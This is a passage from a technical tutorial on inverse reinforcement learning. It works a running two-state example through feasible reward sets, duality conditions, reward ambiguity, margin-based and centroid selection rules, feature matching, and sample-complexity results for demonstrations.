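r_a₁ − r_a + γ(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ r_a₁ ≥ 0.

The difference r_a₁ − r_a is what the expert gains or loses immediately by taking a₁ instead of a. The rest is the effect on later rewards, which involves only r_a₁ because the expert goes back to a₁ from the next step onwards.

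In the original example, moving gives up x immediately but leads to a state worth 10y instead of 9y. The one-step delay reduces this gain of y to 0.9y, so the condition is x ≤ 0.9y, as before.

The two versions give different answers because the expert receives different rewards on the step when it leaves. In the state-only version, it still collects x on that step, so leaving now instead of one step later replaces the next step's x with y. Both rewards arrive at the same time, so the discount factor cancels and the condition is y ≥ x for any γ above zero. In the original version, the expert gives up x now and gains y a step later.

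Adding a reward z for moving covers both versions with a single inequality:

x ≤ (1 − γ)z + γy.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the discount-weighted average reward per step for an expert who moves at once, and the left-hand side is the same average for an expert who stays forever. Setting z = 0 gives x ≤ γy, and setting z = x gives x ≤ y. The choice of where to attach rewards matters more when the expert is less patient. At γ = 0.5, an observed move implies x ≤ y in the state-only version and x ≤ 0.5y in the original.

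### Generating every reward that fits

The inequalities make it possible to test a proposed reward. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, go further and give a formula that generates the whole feasible reward set, the set of all rewards for which the observed policy is optimal. A reward belongs to the set if and only if it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a).

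V can assign any number to each state. The value ζ(s, a) must be zero for the expert's action and can be any non-negative number for every other action.

To derive the formula, let r be any reward for which the policy is optimal, let V be the policy's value, and let ζ(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a), the loss from taking a once. Then ζ is zero for the expert's action, and it is never negative because the policy is optimal. Substituting r plus the discounted next value for Q and rearranging gives the formula. For the converse, choose any V and any ζ subject to these conditions, and compute r from the formula. For the expert's action, the formula reduces to the Bellman consistency equation, so V is the policy's value. Any other action is worth V(s) − ζ(s, a), which is at most V(s), so the policy is optimal.

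A modeller can thus choose any value for each state and any non-negative action gap for each action the expert doesn't take, then compute a reward from these choices. The following rewards all make moving optimal in the running example.

| V(A) | V(B) | ζ for staying | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | −4.1 | 0 | 1 |
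| 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 11 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the true reward. The other rows include one that penalises staying in A and neither rewards nor penalises B, one that gives a large reward for the journey, and two that give the same reward whatever happens.

With 20 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 80 numbers. The formula replaces them with 20 values, which the policy does not constrain, and 60 gaps, which it constrains only to be non-negative. Even perfect knowledge of a deterministic policy therefore does not determine any of the 80 numbers or establish an equation between them.

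The observation still excludes most rewards. Every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, and has more than one only when there are ties. The feasible reward sets of the trillion possible policies therefore divide up the space of rewards, overlapping only at their edges, and observing the policy identifies one of these sets. The running example has two policies, so observing a move excludes half the space.

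If the expert sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, ζ must be zero for both. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the constraints depend only on whether the expert takes an action, not how often. An expert who leaves A half the time and one who leaves a tenth of the time would both have to be exactly indifferent, with x = 0.9y when moving gives no reward. Models of noisy experts also use the frequencies.

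*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the formula to a fixed number of decisions by giving each stage its own V and ζ. The reward can then also change from stage to stage, which makes it easy to explain an expert who stays in A today and moves tomorrow. A modeller who believes that the reward is constant must add that as a constraint.

The discount factor may be unknown too. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the feasible set to pairs of a reward and a discount factor, which enlarges it considerably. With y = 1, z = 0 and γ = 0.9, seeing the expert move rules out x = 0.95. But an expert with γ = 0.96 would move at that reward, so a modeller who doesn't know the expert's discount factor can conclude only that x is less than 1.

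Earlier work mostly looked for one good reward. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the feasible reward set has since become a common framework for IRL theory. Researchers can use it to tell which conclusions follow from the expert's behaviour and which follow from a rule for choosing one reward. They can also develop methods to estimate the set from samples.

### The same set from linear programming

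Operations researchers derived similar conditions through inverse optimisation, the study of which objectives make an observed decision optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, trace its early methods to problems such as inferring the costs of roads from a traveller's shortest path. These methods compared the observed decision with every possible alternative. In 2001, Ahuja and Orlin made this comparison unnecessary by showing that the inverse of a linear programme can also be a linear programme. Their result applies to MDPs because an MDP is equivalent to a linear programme.

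Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, used inverse optimisation to infer how patients value different states of health from the decisions they made. This avoids asking patients abstract questions, which has serious drawbacks. They assumed that patients maximise their expected quality-adjusted life years, a measure that weights each year of life by the patient's state of health, and looked for weights that made the patients' decisions optimal. They applied this to the timing of a liver transplant from a living donor, where the patient can have the operation now or wait. Like the move from A to B, the operation can't be reversed.

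The conditions use the expert's occupancy measure μ instead of the policy. Let μ₀(s) be the probability of starting in state s. The observed behaviour is optimal for a reward r if and only if there are state values V such that

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action, and

Σₛ μ₀(s) V(s) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a).

The inequalities are the constraints of the linear programme for V*, so the left-hand side of the equation is an upper bound on the expected return of any policy from the start. The right-hand side is the expected return of the expert's policy. The difference between them is the duality gap, and if it is zero, the expert's policy is optimal.

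Suppose x = 1.3, y = 1 and z = 0. The inequality for staying requires V(A) to be at least 13, but an expert who moves earns 9. No choice of V can bring the duality gap below 4, so this reward isn't feasible. If x = 0.5 instead, V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10 satisfy all the inequalities and reduce the gap to zero.

These conditions agree with the formula from Metelli and colleagues. The slack of a pair (s, a) is the amount by which V(s) exceeds the right-hand side of the inequality for that pair. The flow equations for occupancy measures imply that the duality gap is the sum of μ(s, a) times the slack over all pairs. Neither factor can be negative, so the gap is zero only if the slack is zero for every pair the expert visits, a condition known as complementary slackness. The slack is ζ in the formula, which also has to be zero for the expert's actions.

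The duality conditions correspond to the looser definition of an optimal expert, so they can differ from the formula in states that the expert never reaches. If the expert always starts in B, the duality conditions allow any rewards for staying in A and leaving it, but the formula still restricts these rewards if the modeller knows what the expert would do in A.

*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) points out another advantage of duality, that the expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated and can even depend on the whole history. For example, an expert might always stay in A for exactly one step and then move. No policy that depends only on the state reproduces this, but its occupancy measure is easy to compute: 1 stay, 0.9 moves and 8.1 visits to B. Both actions in A have positive occupancy, so both must have zero slack, which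 means the expert must be indifferent between them. If moving gives no reward, x must therefore equal 0.9y.

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) apply the same approach to continuous states and actions, such as positions and forces, in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. There are then infinitely many inequalities and V is an unknown function, so they restrict V to combinations of chosen functions and enforce only a random sample of the inequalities. In finite problems, their conditions reduce to those of Metelli and colleagues.

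The duality gap is also useful when the expert is only approximately optimal, because the smallest gap that V can achieve is the reward the expert forgoes. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) allows a small positive gap for this reason and because estimates of the occupancy measure contain errors. In the example with y = 1 and z = 0, x = 0.9 is the limit for an optimal expert, but an expert who may forgo up to 1 unit in total could still move at x = 1. A tolerance means little unless the modeller fixes the scale of the reward, since dividing any reward by a large enough number makes the loss tiny. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

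Kim and colleagues also describe the feasible set geometrically. A reward is a direction in the space that contains the polytope of occupancy measures. It is feasible if no point of the polytope is further in that direction than the expert's occupancy measure. A corner is furthest in a wide range of directions, but a point on the edge between two corners is furthest only in directions perpendicular to that edge. Deterministic policies are at the corners, so a reward only has to satisfy inequalities to explain one, whereas a reward that explains a mixture must also satisfy an equation.

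### What the policy leaves open

The feasible reward set always contains the zero reward and every other constant reward, so consistency with the observed behaviour is a poor test of whether a reward is the right one. A solver given only the constraints may well return the zero reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

Degenerate rewards need not be constant. A reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for every other action makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, but it only restates the policy. It doesn't explain the expert's choices or give any guidance in a new environment. The positive rewards can't vary freely between states, although Cao and colleagues suggest that they can be any positive numbers. If the expert stays in A, a reward of 1 for staying and 100 in B would make leaving better,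 even with no reward for the move.

The observed policy also doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision. An expert with x = 0.5 and y = 1 makes the same decisions as one with x = 50 and y = 100. The scale doesn't affect comparisons between policies within the problem, but it matters when the expert has to weigh these rewards against something outside it, such as a toll of 3 for using the road to B. An expert with x = 0.5 and y = 1 would pay the toll, because it would lose 4 by staying in A for ever instead of leaving. If x = 0.05 and y = 0.1, the loss would be only 0.4 and the expert would refuse.

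A subtler ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the expert goes from s to s′. Along any path, the terms cancel in pairs:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Choosing a different V in the formula for the feasible set changes every policy's expected reward from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and others showed in 1999 that such a change preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

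In the running example, let Φ be 0 in A and 10 in B. Shaping leaves the reward for staying at 0.5, adds 9 to the reward for moving, and subtracts 1 from the reward in B. The expert now receives 9 for moving and nothing afterwards. If A and B are jobs, the expert likes the work in B under the original reward but wants the signing bonus under the shaped one, and observing their choices in this environment cannot distinguish the two rewards.

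The two descriptions can lead to different predictions when the environment changes. If the journey takes seven steps, the expert with the original reward stays in A. A learner who has recorded "9 for leaving A" predicts that the expert will leave, because 9 is more than the 5 from staying. The result about every MDP still holds if the shaping terms are applied to the new transitions. The expert would then receive the 9 on arriving in B, and discounting would reduce it to 0.9⁶ × 9, or about 4.78, which is less than the 5 from staying. A table of rewards for states and actions has the old transitions built into it, so the learner can't make this correction without knowing which part of the reward came from shaping.

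Shaping accounts for only part of the feasible set, as Cao and colleagues also note. It changes Q by the same amount for every action in a state, so it leaves every action gap unchanged. The rewards x = 0.5 and x = 0, both with y = 1 and z = 0, have gaps of 0.4 and 0.9, so no shaping can turn one into the other. The expert moves under both, so the observed policy doesn't determine the size of the gap either. Metelli and colleagues explain that observing an action shows that it is optimal, but not how bad the alternatives are.

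One way to learn about the gaps is to assume that the expert sometimes chooses worse actions, with probabilities that depend on Q. Another is to observe the expert in several environments and keep only the rewards that fit its behaviour in all of them. For example, if the modeller can vary the number of steps n on the road to B, and no step of the journey gives any reward, the expert leaves A when x is less than 0.9ⁿy. If the expert leaves when the journey takes six steps but stays when it takes seven, x must be between about 0.48y and 0.53y. This constrains x far more than x ≤ 0.9y does, but it still doesn't determine the scale of the rewards.

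### When optimality restricts behaviour

If rewards can depend on the action in any way, every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, so observing a policy in a single environment cannot refute the optimality model. Restricting the reward can make the model refutable, as the example of the commuter between A and B shows. Control theorists in the 1960s studied a stronger restriction.

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria make a given policy optimal and found methods for some simple cases. A year later, Kalman gave an exact answer for linear systems with quadratic costs. For example, let d be a machine's distance from its target, and suppose d grows at a rate equal to d without correction. A controller applies a correction u = −kd, where k is the gain. The distance then changes at the rate (1 − k)d, so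 the machine returns to its target if k > 1. The controller's total cost is qd² + u² added up over time, where q ≥ 0.

Solving the forward problem for this system relates the gain to the cost by q = k(k − 2). A gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3. A gain of 1.5 would require q = −0.75, which would reward being away from the target. Gains between 1 and 2 therefore bring the machine back but are not optimal for any permitted cost, so an observer who sees one can conclude that the controller is not minimising a cost of this form. For gains above 2, the observer can recover q exactly, because the form of the cost fixes the scale and excludes shaping.

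Kalman's general condition uses a quantity called the return difference. Imagine cutting the feedback loop at one point, injecting a signal there and subtracting the signal that comes back around the loop. The return difference is the result as a multiple of the injected signal. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least 1 at all frequencies. In the example, its square at frequency ω is

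(ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1),

which is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when k is at least 2. Engineers already used this quantity to measure how well feedback protects a system from variations in its components. Kalman's theorem thus connected optimal control with an older idea of what feedback is for.

The condition applies to systems with a single input. Fujii and Narazaki (1984) showed that systems with several inputs must also satisfy a geometric condition. The 1977 letter *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a criterion for systems that, like MDPs, move in separate steps, and discusses how they differ from continuous ones. One difference appears in a machine whose distance from its target doubles at each step unless the controller corrects it. Gains between 1 and 3 make the machine stable, but only those from 1.5 up to just under 2 can be optimal.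 A gain above 2 carries it past the target, when a smaller correction could have left it equally far away on the near side and incurred a smaller penalty.

These restrictions come from the form of the cost as well as from optimality. Kalman's cost penalises the distance d and the correction u separately. If the cost could be (u + kd)², which is also quadratic but includes the product of u and d, any gain k would be optimal, because following the control law u = −kd would have zero cost. This is the continuous counterpart of giving an expert a reward of 1 for whatever it does.

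## Choosing one reward from the many that fit

Suppose the modeller in the running example knows that moving gives zero reward and that x and y are between 0 and 1. The rewards that explain the expert's move then form a triangle with corners at x = 0, y = 0; x = 0, y = 1; and x = 0.9, y = 1. The true reward, x = 0.5 and y = 1, lies on one side of this triangle, but the expert's behaviour does not distinguish it from the other rewards there. To choose one, the modeller has to add a selection rule, and different rules give very different answers.

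### Maximising the margin

Ng and Russell's rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is to prefer the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, state the resulting programme in full. Written with action values, it maximises

Σₛ [ Q^π(s, a₁) − maxₐ Q^π(s, a) ] − c Σₛ |R(s)|,

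where the inner maximum is over all actions except the expert's action a₁. The reward must also satisfy the inequalities that make the policy optimal, and no R(s) may exceed a chosen limit in size.

The expression in brackets is the margin of the expert's action over the second-best one. The limit is necessary because doubling a reward doubles every margin, so without it the programme would have no solution. The last term, weighted by c, penalises large rewards and favours those that are zero in most states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* compares this penalty to regularisation, the statistical practice of penalising a model for complexity. Standard linear programming software can solve the problem.

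In the running example, only state A offers a choice, and the margin there is the action gap, 0.9y − x. The programme therefore maximises

0.9y − x − c(x + y).

Raising x always lowers this expression, so the solution has x = 0. Raising y increases it as long as c is below 0.9, so y = 1. The programme therefore assigns a value of 0 to staying in A, although the true value to the expert is 0.5. It would give the same answer if the true value were 0.1 or 0.89. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set, and the true reward isn't at a corner.

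The answer also depends on the limits on x and y. If both can be between −1 and 1, a small penalty gives x = −1 and y = 1, so the expert now appears to dislike A. Zhu and colleagues prove that the programme returns the zero reward above a certain penalty, and they suggest a penalty just below that threshold to find the simplest reward. Here the threshold is c = 1, and penalties between 0.9 and 1 give x = −1 and y = 0. This simple reward describes an expert who is escaping from A and does not care about B.

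The best argument for a large margin is that it protects the learner against planning errors. If a learner's estimates of the state values are wrong by up to ε, a comparison between two actions can be wrong by up to 2γε. With the true reward, whose gap is 0.4, the learner is certain to choose correctly only if ε is below 0.22. With x = 0 and y = 1, the gap is 0.9 and the limit on ε rises to 0.5. This extra tolerance is a good reason to use the inferred reward to reproduce the policy, but it isn't evidence that the expert has that reward.

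### The early experiments

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on small simulated problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by the programmer Shaz-5, describes and repeats these experiments. In one, the agent travels from the lower left corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the upper right. It chooses among the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The task was to recover the reward from the policy and the transition probabilities. The Gradient reports that a larger penalty produced a simpler reward in the original results. Shaz-5's replication recovered a close approximation of the true reward.

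Another test used the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until it gets there. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, which vary continuously, so the modeller can't list a reward for each state. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of position. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the algorithm checks only a sample of the optimality inequalities, and it penalises violations rather than forbidding them because there may be no combination of the chosen functions that makes the policy exactly optimal. In the replication, the inferred reward captured the structure of the true one.

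Zhu and colleagues ran the original programme on a larger 16 × 16 grid with a 10 per cent chance of a random move, and it took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean the two were proportional. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94 per cent of states. Since the constraints make the expert's policy optimal under the recovered reward, the mismatches in the other 6 per cent are presumably ties between equally good actions, apart from rounding errors.

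In these experiments the true reward was simple, as the rule assumes. In the 5 × 5 grid, for example, only one state had a reward. The results show that the margin and the penalty can recover a simple reward, but are weak evidence that they can recover the reward of an expert with several competing goals.

### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's lane or whether it has just hit another car. The weights are unknown. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return whatever the weights are, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can copy the expert without recovering the reward.

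Their algorithm has the following steps.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the list and return to step 2.

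In the running example, let the features be staying in A and being in B. The expert's feature expectations are 0 and 9. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of always staying, whose feature expectations are 10 and 0. The expert's advantage over this policy is greatest when the weights are proportional to −10 and 9, which gives x = −0.74 and y = 0.67 when scaled to length 1. The optimal policy for this reward is to move, which matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops even though x has the wrong sign.

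Abbeel and Ng prove that this success is general. If the feature expectations of the learner and the expert differ by at most ε, their returns also differ by at most ε, for any true weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. With k features, the number of rounds needed is at most proportional to k/((1 − γ)²ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. If the true reward isn't exactly a combination of the features, the learner's loss grows in proportion to the largest discrepancy, so the guarantee is weak when the modeller leaves out something important to the expert.

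They tested the method on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature for each region and rewards in only a few. They compared the algorithm with a simpler version that replaces step 2 with a geometric projection. The simpler version converged slightly faster.

### Why the copy may be a mixture

Suppose a driver can take a motorway that scores 1 for speed and 0 for scenery, a coast road that scores 0 and 1, or a country road that scores 0.5 on both. The driver always takes the country road. Starting from the motorway, the algorithm tries weights that favour scenery and finds the coast road. No weights now give the country road a higher score than both the motorway and the coast road, so the algorithm stops without finding the country road.

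To match the driver, the learner has to toss a coin before each trip to choose between the motorway and the coast road. It gets the same average speed and scenery as the driver, and so the same expected return for any weights, but it never takes the driver's road. This happens because the algorithm collects policies that are optimal for its trial rewards, while a deterministic expert's feature expectations can lie between those of the collected policies. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect the policies and choose one by hand, and they show that the mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

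Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, avoid such mixtures by working with occupancy measures. Averaging the occupancy measures of several policies gives another valid occupancy measure, which belongs to a policy that depends only on the current state. For the earlier expert, who stays in A for exactly one step and then moves, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gives a mixture that stays for ever with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves at once. Syed and colleagues' equivalent policy stays with probability 0.53 at each step. The expert, the mixture and this policy all have the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected return. But the mixture has a one in ten chance of never leaving A, which would matter if it could be run only once.

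Syed and colleagues also replace the repeated search with a single linear programme. They assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and they find the occupancy measure that maximises the smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. The learner is then at least as good as the expert for every permitted reward, and it may be better. If the country road scored only 0.3 for speed and for scenery, feature matching would still copy the driver, while the linear programme would mix the other two roads equally and gain 0.2 on each feature. This improvement depends on the assumption that the driver likes speed and scenery, because a driver who wanted to avoid both would have good reason to choose the country road.

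In experiments, the linear programme was up to a hundred times faster than an earlier algorithm. It doesn't estimate a reward, and *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* notes that it becomes intractable in large problems. The paper also credits the formulation with inspiring later imitation methods, including generative adversarial imitation learning, which alternates between updating a policy and updating a cost function.

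### Allowing violations

A rule that requires the expert to match or beat every alternative can fail when the demonstrations are imperfect. Suppose the expert leaves A at once in nine demonstrations out of ten and stays for ever in the tenth. Its average return is 9(0.9y − x) higher than the return from always staying, but 0.9y − x lower than the return from always leaving at once. The expert can match or beat both alternatives only if 0.9y − x is zero, so the rule allows only rewards that make the expert indifferent between staying and leaving.

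Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed maximum-margin planning in 2006. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a generalisation of Abbeel and Ng's method with two changes. The required margin grows with the difference between the alternative policy and the expert's, and a slack variable, ξ, allows the constraints to be violated. The method minimises the squared length of the weights plus a penalty on the slack.

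In the example, always staying differs from the expert's average behaviour nine times as much as always moving does, so the required margins could be 9 and 1. The constraints become

9(0.9y − x) ≥ 9 − ξ and −(0.9y − x) ≥ 1 − ξ.

The slack is smallest, at 1.8, when 0.9y − x = 0.8. If the penalty on slack is high enough, the method returns a reward that clearly favours moving, the choice made in most of the demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says the slack variable makes such a non-trivial answer possible, but slack alone isn't enough here, because if both margins were 1, the slack would be smallest at 0.9y − x = 0 and the method would return the zero reward.

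Maximum-margin planning can use an ordinary shortest-path algorithm for route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes one update, in which the algorithm adds the margin to the current reward, making paths unlike the demonstration more attractive, and finds the best path. It then adjusts the weights to raise the reward along the demonstrated path and lower it along the path it found. The paper's own large-scale method includes maximum-margin planning as a special case.

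*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) gives a version that compares single actions instead of whole policies. The expert's action must beat every other action in the same state by at least 1 minus a slack variable, which is separate for each state and action. The programme minimises half the squared length of the weights plus a penalty on the total slack. The modeller can solve it in one step, without repeatedly solving the forward problem, but needs to know the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. The slack variables also show where the demonstrations fit badly, since a slack above 1 means that the expert's action is worse than the alternative under the inferred reward.

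In the running example with a high penalty on slack, Dong's programme gives x = −0.55 and y = 0.50. The inferred reward for staying is again negative, because the programme's objective is lowest when the margin comes partly from raising y and partly from lowering x. Dong lists the remaining ambiguity of the reward as one of the programme's limitations.

Using slack means treating conflicting demonstrations as errors, but they can also come from an expert whose goal changes. Zhu and colleagues simulate a snake that chases a reward around a 48 × 48 grid, where a new reward appears at random each time it collects one. A single reward function would have to explain moves in opposite directions from the same cell, and would probably be zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the trajectory at each change of goal and infer a separate reward for each part. They knew when the goal changed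 in this simulation, but a modeller of a real animal would have to estimate it.

### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli consider a learner that must act in a new environment with no further information about the reward. The learner can pick any feasible reward and hope it is the right one, or guard against the worst feasible reward. On the seven-step road to B, leaving could lose up to 4.22 (if x = 0.9 and y = 1), while staying could lose up to 4.78 (if x = 0 and y = 1). The most cautious learner would toss a weighted coin once and leave with probability 0.53, which limits the expected loss to 2.24. Lazzati and Metelli object that this cautious approach can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

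They prefer to minimise the average loss over the feasible rewards. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so this amounts to planning with the centroid (mean) of those rewards. For the triangle in the running example, the centroid is x = 0.3 and y = 0.67. A learner using this reward leaves A if the road to B takes at most seven steps, whereas the true expert leaves if it takes at most six. The close agreement is luck, since the centroid would be the same if the true x were 0.1.

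Averaging requires a decision about how to weight the rewards, and equal weights can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any behaviour. For example, if x and y are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, moving is optimal for 45 per cent of rewards and staying for 55 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli prove that equal weights on all rewards between −1 and 1 can also create this bias. They remove it by limiting the state values and action gaps instead of the rewards, with limits on the values that depend on the policy. Every deterministic policy then has an equal share of the rewards in the original environment, though not necessarily in the new one.

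The state values V that generate the feasible rewards range equally far above and below zero, so they average zero in the centroid. The losses ζ for the actions the expert doesn't take range from zero to a fixed limit, so they average half that limit. In the states the expert visits, the rescaled centroid is therefore 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. In states the expert doesn't visit, the estimate gives each action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions.

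The centroid reward merely restates the policy. An agent optimising it in a new environment repeats the demonstrated actions wherever possible. An advantage is that the learner can estimate it without knowing the transition probabilities. The learner only needs to see every state that the expert visits, in trajectories at least as long as the number of states. If the expert visits 20 states and reaches each in at least a tenth of trajectories, 60 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability.

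Lazzati and Metelli's simulations confirm that the centroid leads the learner to repeat the expert's behaviour. On a 10 × 10 grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction. The policy based on the centroid was similar to one designed to reproduce the expert's state-action frequencies as closely as possible. Because these simulations compare the learner with a policy built to imitate the expert, they don't measure how well it would serve an expert with a known reward.

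In the running example, repeating an action can lose the learner reward. Suppose the two actions in A swap effects, so that "stay" now leads to B and "move" remains in A, but their rewards are unchanged. The true expert would take "stay" and earn 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Under the centroid, taking "move" at every step earns 1 each time, for a discounted total of 10, while going to B earns 9. The learner therefore takes "move" for ever and earns nothing under the true reward.

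### Which rule to use for copying and for transfer

The table compares the rewards that these rules select after seeing the expert move, and what each reward implies in two changed environments.

| Rule | Staying | Moving | In B | Leaves A if the road takes | Ends up, if the actions swap effects, in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | up to 6 steps | B |
| Ng and Russell's programme, rewards from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | any number of steps | B |
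| Abbeel and Ng's trial reward | −0.74 | 0 | 0.67 | any number of steps | B |
| Dong's soft margin | −0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | any number of steps | B |
| Centroid of the triangle | 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 | up to 7 steps | B |
| Lazzati and Metelli's centroid | 0 | 1 | 1 | any number of steps | A |

Every reward in the table makes moving the only optimal choice in the original environment, so all of them are safe for copying. A large margin is an advantage here because it makes the copy less sensitive to planning errors. Feature matching is better if the expert may not be optimal, since its guarantee doesn't depend on the expert's optimality.

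None of the rules is safe for transfer. Under the margin-based rewards, the learner goes to B however long the road is. If the road takes 20 steps, going there is worth only 1.22 under the true reward, compared with 5 for staying. Lazzati and Metelli regard margin maximisation as a heuristic justified mainly for imitation. Their own centroid does no better on the longer road, and is the only reward in the table that fails when the actions swap effects. The centroid of the triangle does best, but it relies on knowing that moving has zero reward and that x and y aren't negative. For a modeller with such knowledge, averaging over the remaining rewards is a reasonable hedge.

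Observing the expert in another environment is more reliable than any of these rules. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite results that two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve the ambiguity left by a single environment. Their method chooses which environments to request demonstrations in, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. Those results assume an expert who randomises in a known way.

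A deterministic expert reveals less about the reward. If the modeller also sees the expert stay in A when the road takes seven steps, x must be between 0.48y and 0.9y, but the reward chosen within that range still depends on the rule. Maximising the sum of the margins from the two environments gives x = 0.9 and y = 1, the opposite extreme from before. Staying and moving then tie in the original environment, so a policy that is optimal for this reward may not copy the expert even there.

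## Working from a limited number of demonstrations

So far the modeller has known the expert's action in every state. Real demonstrations are recorded trajectories, in which the expert visits some states often and others never. If the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state shows what the expert does there. Learning about an expert who randomises takes more visits. If the true chance of moving out of state A is one half, for example, the modeller needs about 96 visits to A to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

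With a deterministic expert, the demonstrations only have to reach each state once. Suppose a tenth of trajectories pass through some state. The chance that n trajectories all miss it is 0.9ⁿ, so 29 trajectories are enough to see it with 95 per cent probability. A state that appears in one trajectory in a hundred needs 299. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) derive a similar requirement for IRL, where the number of expert trajectories needed depends on how rare the rarest state on the expert's path is, but not on how accurately the modeller wants to estimate the feasible rewards.

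### Copying the expert over long trajectories

Determinism also affects how a learner's mistakes add up. A learner that copies actions may make one early mistake and reach states where it has no demonstrations to follow. If it errs on a fraction e of the H steps in a trajectory, its chance of making at least one error is up to eH. Each error can reduce the total reward by up to H when the reward per step is between 0 and 1, so the expected loss can be of order eH². Researchers had concluded from this argument that the number of demonstrations must grow with the square of the horizon H.

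Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic for deterministic experts. Their learner has a set Π of candidate policies and picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Suppose the total reward of a trajectory is always between 0 and R. With n trajectories, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected return is below the expert's by at most

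8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. If each step can pay up to 1, then R = H, and the number of trajectories needed for a given loss grows only linearly with the horizon. With 20 states and 4 actions, about 2,500 trajectories guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of R with 95 per cent probability, however long the trajectories are.

The proof considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. The learner and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere along a trajectory is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. The demonstrations are samples of the expert's trajectories, so they limit this chance directly. A disagreement reduces the return by at most R, with no further factor of H.

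The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates; otherwise the remaining error can again grow with the horizon. The policy must also be the same at every step, or at least share its parameters across steps. An expert with a deadline may need a separate policy for each step, which multiplies log|Π| by H and brings back the quadratic growth. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, so this gain comes from determinism alone.

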